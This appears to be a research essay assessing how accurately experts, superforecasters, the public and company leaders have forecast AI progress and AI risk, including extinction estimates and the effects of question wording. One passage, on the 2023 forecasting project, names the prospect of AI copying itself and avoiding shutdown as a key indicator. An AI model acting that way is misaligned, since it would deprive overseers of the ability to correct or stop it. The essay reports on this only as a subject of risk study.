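The overall errors are −5 points for the internet group and −22 points for the AI group. Chance is unlikely to explain the second error. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, and if the true success rate were 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, four or fewer would succeed only about 0.4% of the time.

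The trial provides much less evidence about how far AI improves a novice's chances. The overall median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25. The trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both the forecast and a large drop in success. Because so few novices succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, even in the group without AI, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI.

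Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters probably overestimated how much AI would help, but by less than the headline numbers suggest.

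The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people using AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues overestimated the effect of AI even more than the forecasters did, assuming success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. They note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. METR's first trial with software developers fits the same pattern. People may overestimate AI's effects in trials because they overestimate the effects of whatever is being tested.

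After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that if someone repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They therefore expect very little improvement in four years, and their forecasts could easily turn out too low.

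### Accidents and cybercrime

None of the four main surveys has a resolved forecast of an AI accident or cyberattack. LEAP panelists made their first detailed forecasts of this kind in May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by the end of 2050. The public gave 35%. Superforecasters gave 70%, slightly more than experts, although they usually give extinction a much lower probability than experts do.

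The cybercrime forecasts can be checked sooner. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Continuing the recent trend would give about $87 billion, so the median expert expected growth to slow even with rapid AI progress. If losses follow the trend, the forecasts will be too low, but that won't prove AI caused the difference, because online fraud was growing quickly anyway.

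In October 2026, Epoch AI published data indicating that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This is some evidence that better hacking ability hasn't yet led to more harm. Without an earlier forecast of that number, though, the data can't show whether forecasts were too low or too high.

Other experts expect serious harm much sooner than the LEAP panel does. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a June 2026 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more, but they surely overlap. The study's definition of "catastrophic" included a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses,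 or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's question about catastrophe requires more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 0.08% chance of causing that by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid.

### Extinction

In the XPT, the median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

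The usual ESPAI figure is 5%, the median answer in 2023 to a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean of the 1,321 answers was 16.2%, raised by a minority who gave very high figures. The question had no deadline, and humanity could be disempowered without dying out, so the 5% doesn't mean that AI researchers were more worried than the XPT's AI experts. In a separate question about the long-run effects of HLMI, the median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%, but the mean was only 9%, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The answer format can also greatly change such small probabilities.

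Waiting until 2100 will hardly help to decide between extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score them. If it survives, the errors will be −0.03 and −0.004. The forecasts imply survival probabilities of 97% and 99.62%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

### Accurate forecasters don't agree about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each XPT participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

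The 38 questions were a weak test of judgment about AI. Only a few concerned AI, so good forecasts of hydrogen prices could offset bad forecasts of mathematics benchmarks. With only 38 questions, luck also affects each person's score enough to hide a modest correlation. AI experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI outcomes that occurred, and they also gave higher estimates of extinction risk, but the overall accuracy scores can't show whether those two facts are related.

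The participants most and least worried about AI disagreed about extinction but made similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. Where their forecasts for 2024 matched, the results for that year can't favour either group. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a general view of how fragile the world is.

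The institute found that participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what will happen. A reader of the announcement noted, however, that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had done very well in recent forecasting contests, put the risk of AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster did. The reader warned that so few examples are weak evidence.

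In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. They gave even less weight to progress in many other AI capabilities, which most benchmark forecasts are about.

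### If they underestimated progress, do they underestimate risk?

Many people conclude from the benchmark results that forecasts of AI risk have been too low. Their premise, that forecasters have underestimated AI progress, is mostly right. According to Todd, it is particularly true of superforecasters, who give some of the lowest extinction estimates. The novice trial and the AI Digest forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are exceptions.

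The argument also assumes that faster progress means more danger, and the forecasters agree. The median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But even if superforecasters became certain of rapid progress and raised their extinction estimate by the same factor of five, it would go from 0.38% to about 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

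The assumption that forecasters got everything else right is harder to defend. Someone who gives a dangerous capability a 20% chance of arriving, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does, puts the overall risk at 1%. If the capability is in fact certain to arrive but has only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, that overall figure is correct even though the capability forecast was far too low. The biology forecasts may contain both errors, since forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did but overestimated how many novices would succeed with its help.

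Forecasters may also underestimate how quickly society responds. In the 2023 project, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the greater attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. In June 2026, LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This came close to meeting the question's terms but didn't, because Anthropic had already released the models.

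The best argument for raising the low estimates is about timing. Both groups in the 2023 project expected AI to exceed human thinking in nearly all economically important areas by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

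AI researchers expected to wait 27 years for a solution to the famous open problem in mathematics, and they waited about three. Moving the sceptics' date earlier by the same 24 years, to 2426, would change nothing before 2100. Shortening their 427-year wait in the same proportion would move the date to about 2070, and much of the harm they expect over the next thousand years could then come this century. But that proportional correction is based on one of the largest misses on record, and the forecasts for laundry and house wiring don't support it. The benchmark errors are therefore a reason to raise the lowest extinction estimates somewhat, but we can't tell from them whether 3% or 20% is nearer the truth.

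## Does the error depend on who is asked?

If one group of forecasters had erred much less than the others, planners could use its forecasts instead of correcting everyone's. The groups to compare are the public, AI experts, superforecasters, the heads of AI companies and people who write scenarios of very fast progress. They have rarely answered the same questions, and how organisers picked participants may explain some of the differences between their forecasts.

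### The public

In the first three LEAP surveys, the public expected less AI progress than the experts in about 70% of comparable forecasts, and more in about 20%. But the two groups' views overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time. The experts' forecasts for FrontierMath were too low, and the public's were further off.

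The gap between the public and the other groups is widest for distant dates. In spring 2026, the public's median date for an eight-hour time horizon was 2037, while the experts' was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. But for the end of 2026, the public expected a time horizon about twice the record when the survey opened, almost as long as the other groups expected. The two medians may come from different people, but as a group the public saw how fast AI was improving and expected that pace to slow, even more than the experts did.

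LEAP's public panel isn't a random sample of Americans. Murphy and colleagues invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. They then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college education, and weighted the answers to match the US population on age, income, party and other characteristics. Weighting can't correct for members being unusually willing to spend half an hour on forecasts for $8. But carelessness probably doesn't explain the low forecasts, because members who had forecast accurately in other studies expected about as much progress as those who hadn't.

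The XPT also had a comparison group of educated members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. This gap is far larger than any between the tournament's own groups. However, the score covers all the resolved subjects, including hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and doesn't measure whether forecasts were too high or too low, so it can't show that the public expected too little of AI.

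Opinion polls add little evidence on this question. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they think AI will affect the country over the next twenty years, but Murphy and colleagues point out that the answers don't refer to any measurable outcome. An answer such as "negative" therefore can't be checked as a forecast.

### How superforecasters caught up

Most of LEAP's superforecasters had finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a US government forecasting tournament, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting website. Murphy and colleagues invited 67 superforecasters and 60 took part, so self-selection had little effect on the makeup of the group.

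Superforecasters' record is mostly on geopolitical questions, where it often pays to assume that little will change. The same assumption did well across the XPT as a whole but badly on AI benchmarks. The AI experts in that tournament gave somewhat earlier dates for AI capabilities than other participants did, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Language models then improved quickly, and the experts' forecasts were closer. A larger difference, still unresolved, is over whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

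By 2026 superforecasters had moved closer to the experts. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP panelists predicted how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is comparable to electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average answers of panelists who answered both times.

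| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. On a few questions, they moved past the experts' forecasts. For example, their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts'. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

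The type of question may also have helped superforecasters. By 2026 METR had published years of data on time horizons, which forecasters who are good at extrapolating trends could use. In 2022 there was much less data on language models to extrapolate from. Superforecasters also spent more time on their answers, with a median of 90 minutes on each of the early LEAP surveys, compared with 44 for experts.

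It is too early to say that superforecasters are now the better guide to AI. In LEAP's first three surveys, they expected less progress than the experts in 26% of forecasts and more in only 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. Their earlier dates for eight-hour tasks and AGI can't be scored yet, and will count against them if progress slows.

### Which experts reply

Murphy and colleagues invited leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers to take surveys, and paid about $167 per survey. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on their lists completed at least one. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry.

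People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they will do the most good and takes a strong interest in AI risk, made up about 28% of those who replied but 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up only 8% of those who replied but 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct both imbalances barely changed the results. However, weighting assumes that the few laboratory employees who replied think like the many who didn't. If the people closest to unreleased models were both the busiest and the most optimistic, the panel's forecasts would be too low, and weighting could not reveal the error.

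A different mix of fields would probably not have reduced the error much. When LEAP's organisers compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists and industry staff made similar forecasts, despite the reputation of economists for doubting AI and of industry staff for overselling it.

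ESPAI reached a far broader group of researchers. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could contact who had published in six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and about 15% took part. A reader replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

The survey's lead author responds to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, which means few people can have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

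AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and those who replied expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk. A representative survey would therefore probably have given slightly earlier dates for HLMI.

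These checks can't rule out that people with certain opinions were less likely to reply, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't. But nonresponse is a poor explanation for an error as large as the one on the famous mathematics problem, and it is much more likely that nearly the whole field was wrong. If none of the respondents expected a solution by 2026, about 59% of the researchers who didn't reply would have had to expect one for half of the whole group to have done so.

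### An unusual crowd

The AI Digest respondents were fairly new to the field, and most came through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, much sooner than the researchers in ESPAI did.

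Comparisons within the survey don't suggest that these short timelines explain its good benchmark forecasts. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Their average score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. Higher forecasts were closer on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low, but further off on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high.

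Epoch AI also points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about timelines. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with that view may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think they are weak evidence of how soon machines will do people's jobs. A forecaster's date for HLMI is therefore a poor guide to how well they will predict next year's scores.

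### The heads of AI companies

Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most LEAP experts expected it later. Company leaders know about unreleased models, which should help them make better forecasts. But they also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

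Todd finds that they were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. As a date error, that is between zero and −1 year. A year seems minor beside the 28 years by which the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 missed on the famous mathematics problem, but it can mean waiting three times as long as predicted. If the same proportion held for a five-year prediction, the wait could be 15 years.

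AI Forecast Ledger, a website with no named author, gives a harsher verdict in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it counted five settled forecasts, and only one, about the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Three of the four it marks as missed came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

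The two verdicts are compatible. The ledger's author picks the loudest predictions, which are more likely than most to fail, and gives a forecast that comes true a year late the same mark as one that never comes true, whereas Todd measures the delay. Todd also has a stake in the answer, because critics accused him of believing company hype after he argued in March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030. If the leaders were nearly right, he was too, although he reports that several of his own forecasts were much too low.

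The boldest of these forecasts is Anthropic's prediction that what it calls powerful AI will exist by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this about a 6% chance in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, using its own definition of powerful AI, though it thinks such systems are more likely than not within ten years. Redwood credits Anthropic with making a prediction at all, since many companies avoid making ones that anyone could check.

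### AI 2027 marked by its own authors

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains enough numerical predictions to be scored. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that by early 2026 AI progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a milestone predicted for a year after publication would take about 18 months.

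| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 points |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | +$2 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | −4 months |

The forecasters got 65% by averaging predictions within each subject, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaging the subjects. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the forecasters consider less important. The score for time horizons depends on whether progress is compared with a graph they published, which contained an error, or with their model. Progress was at 66% of the graph's pace but 104% of the pace in one of the model's central projections. Readers who relied on the graph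 in 2025 could reasonably use the lower figure.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the project had dropped the oldest predictions, including the one about SWE-bench Verified. It also acknowledged some clear misses, including the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of the year. Its largest error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the AI Digest respondents had also done.

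An outside reader graded the AI-2027 scenario more leniently than its authors did, even though authors have an obvious reason to be lenient with their own work. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, put progress only about a month behind the scenario.

The scenario describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, and its dates can be much earlier than a median forecast. A slower pace than the scenario's therefore doesn't prove that they expected too much. In the scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median date of 2030 for this. If it happens in 2028, the scenario will have been about a year too early and Lifland's median about two years too late.

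The graders also overlap. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on its authors' own figure of 70% to 90%. Lifland helped run the AI Digest survey and grade *AI 2027*, and Epoch AI wrote its analysis of that survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project has published a spreadsheet of its numerical predictions and their outcomes, so readers can recalculate the averages.

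## How much does the wording of a question move the answer?

People with the same beliefs about AI can give forecasts decades apart depending on how a question is worded. Some of the forecast error therefore comes from the question, and finding better forecasters wouldn't remove it. The best evidence comes from surveys that randomly assigned members of the same group to different versions of a question, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who saw each version already held different views.

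### A year or a probability

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. Half of the researchers gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and usually 50 years. For HLMI the longest period was 40 years, a mistake from an early round that the organisers kept so that the rounds stayed comparable. A consistent person's answers would lie on the same curve in either format.

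In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the estimated year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving was 2040 among researchers asked for years and 2057 among those asked for probabilities, or 17 and 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts lists the median answers before any curve-fitting.

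| What researchers read | Median answer |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 5 years |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 20 years |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 50 years |
| HLMI within 10 years | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 50% |

Researchers who gave probabilities predicted a wait twice as long as those who named years, for both a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI. The question format can also affect whether forecasts turn out too early or too late. If HLMI arrives in 2045, the researchers who named years will have been 5 years too early, and those who gave probabilities 12 years too late.

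The same effect appears in forecasts about specific jobs. Researchers asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of those asked instead for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

This may be because people treat the printed numbers as a guide to the sensible range. Someone who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" may spread their probabilities across those periods, while someone who has to name a year chooses their own range. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found format effects on every prediction question in the 2016 round. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The tasks that have resolved don't show which is more accurate either, because a format that makes all dates later will look worse on the Putnam mathematics contest,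 where the forecast was far too late, and better on folding laundry, where it was too early.

The question format may help explain why ESPAI's first HLMI date, 2061, was later than the dates in earlier polls, which had mostly asked for years rather than probabilities. It doesn't explain why the date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, because both rounds used the same mix of questions asking for years and questions asking for probabilities. Even the researchers who gave probabilities in 2023 expected a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast implied.

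### Every task or every occupation

A larger gap separates HLMI from what AI Impacts calls full automation of labour, when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, 69 years apart. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions included the same instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

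Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several differences that might matter. Only the researchers asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain most of a 69-year gap, the other researchers would have to think it quite likely that something would hold back science for decades.

The researchers who answered about occupations had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The date for all occupations depends on the hardest one to automate, so thinking about a hard one first could easily lead them to give a later date. The HLMI date likewise depends on the hardest task, but nobody asked researchers to think of one. This seems the most plausible explanation, although AI Impacts hasn't tested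 it separately.

Some researchers may have thought that occupations involve physical work in a way that tasks don't. The jobs they named as the last to be automated give this idea little support, because the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Others may have ignored the instruction and predicted when employers would actually replace people.

Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave both that date and the later one for full automation of occupations, and 13 gave neither. If machines become able to do all human work in 2047, the HLMI forecast will be exactly right, but the occupations forecast from the same survey will be 69 years too late.

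### From three answers to one curve

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each researcher's three answers has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the answers exactly but usually not all three. When it can't, their fitting method tends to match two and fit the third poorly. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

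How the curves are combined matters more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose five researchers give HLMI by 2040 a 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% chance. The mean is 33%, but the median is 10%. If they give 20%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100% for a later year, the mean is 77% and the median is 95%. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher, which makes the group look more certain about when HLMI will arrive.

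Averaging the years instead would not give a useful figure, because some researchers answered "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, and one "never" in every 220 answers is enough to produce that.

Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the 1% answer were 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean would fall only to about 5%, but the geometric method would give 1%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the unadjusted survey answers because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can pull the result to zero.

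| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These figures come from Adamczewski, whose rerun of the original method puts the occupations date at 2110 instead of the published 2116. His combined date is 26 years later than the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) date that most people quote. Nearly all of this difference comes from including the occupations answers, since he found that changing the method barely moved the 50% date for either question alone. Using the median instead of the mean mostly affects the early and late dates, and he has very low confidence that the median is better.

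He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year. Even those dates don't show how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### Percentages and odds

Wording has its largest known effect on estimates of very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the XPT describes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first read ten examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random American newborn becomes president.

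| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimates in the last column are lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. The public's estimate of the chance of AI extinction was about five times the superforecasters' 0.38% when expressed as a percentage, but only a third of the chance of a random newborn becoming president when expressed as odds.

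The institute introduced odds and examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Percentages may lead people to choose whole numbers, which makes 1% look like the smallest natural answer. People also usually see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins. The examples included events with a chance of one in millions, which could have suggested how small a number to give for an unlikely event.

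*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less likely than "1 in 20". Someone trying to express the same level of worry might therefore choose a lower number when answering in odds, but surely not hundreds of thousands of times lower. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested testing this directly by showing some people the rare events as percentages and showing others common events, such as rolling a five on a die, as odds.

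The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who are used to low probabilities, and for experts who had already settled on a number. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If answering in odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by a factor of 100, it would be about 1 in 26,000. Grace and colleagues doubt that examples would drastically lower their respondents' estimates, because researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. But those researchers also answered in percentages, so their answers don't show what they would have said in odds.

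ESPAI has its own evidence of inconsistency. In 2023 each researcher answered one of three questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances of any kind, since the first is one case of the second. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Describing how a disaster would happen can make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely. But the doubling exaggerates the effect. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, and the means differ by only about three points.

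Some changes in wording make no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some researchers an extra example about preventing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

### Numbers printed beside the question

Organisers often print the latest value of a quantity next to the question so that everyone starts from the same information, but an out-of-date value can mislead all the respondents in the same way. AI Digest's respondents read that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI later found that this total relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at OpenAI and $0.9 billion at Anthropic, or $6.4 billion together.

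The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the printed figure. If respondents had applied the same multiple to the correct figure of $6.4 billion, they would have forecast $21.8 billion, removing 40% of the $14.4 billion error. Adding the same dollar increase instead would have given $17.7 billion and removed only 12%. Either way, most of the error came from expecting too little growth. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question in the survey.

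On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers gave the record as 55% when the survey opened and changed it to 71.7% several weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3. The best score they accepted was between the two, so early respondents saw a figure that was too low and later ones saw one that was too high. Epoch AI found that some of the more cautious respondents had reasoned from 55%, which would have lowered the median. The median forecast was still too high, so a low starting value doesn't guarantee a low forecast.

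The median FrontierMath forecast also jumped after the organisers updated the printed record score. But respondents had just heard about o3, so the jump doesn't show how much the printed score influenced them.

Outdated figures are usually too low, because benchmark records can't fall and AI revenue and use have been growing. People who start from an outdated figure will therefore tend to forecast too low. The printed values for revenue, Cybench and LEAP's question about work hours were too low, and so were all three forecasts. More recent figures would have reduced these errors without any change in how respondents reasoned, even though the errors look like a general tendency to underestimate AI.

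### A forecast of votes

The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios is about what the panelists were forecasting. They had predicted a share of votes, but Murphy and colleagues initially reported their average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses an example to show how far apart the possible readings are. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel is 90% likely to favour the rapid scenario if progress is rapid and 20% likely to favour it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel favours the rapid scenario is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

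To predict the percentage of votes for "rapid", the panelist has to estimate how the panel would vote if progress is rapid and if it isn't. Suppose they expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, and the average, weighted by how likely they think each case is, is 35%. The institute scores forecasts by their squared error, so 35% is the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the result in the more likely case.

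Under the same assumptions, a panelist who predicts that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives rapid progress only about a 5% chance. This shows how far a vote share can be from a probability, but the splits are invented, so 5% isn't an estimate of what the experts believed.

Many panelists may have answered the simpler question anyway. The scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped a question about students' use of AI because so many people misunderstood it. If panelists read the scenario question differently, the average of 23% mixes probabilities with vote shares, and correcting the report can't separate them.

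The institute corrected the wording in the report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended asking panelists to predict how the panel would vote. He argued that the institute can score those forecasts by counting votes, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest. He also argued that a panelist who would call any progress rapid can still usefully predict what the others will say. The question was one of 18 and had little effect on the report's main findings.

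titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but thinks that the institute should have asked directly for the probability of each scenario and used a separate question for scoring. The vote can't replace the direct question, because two panelists can predict the same split for opposite reasons. One may expect rapid progress and a panel that recognises it, while the other thinks the panel will choose almost at random.

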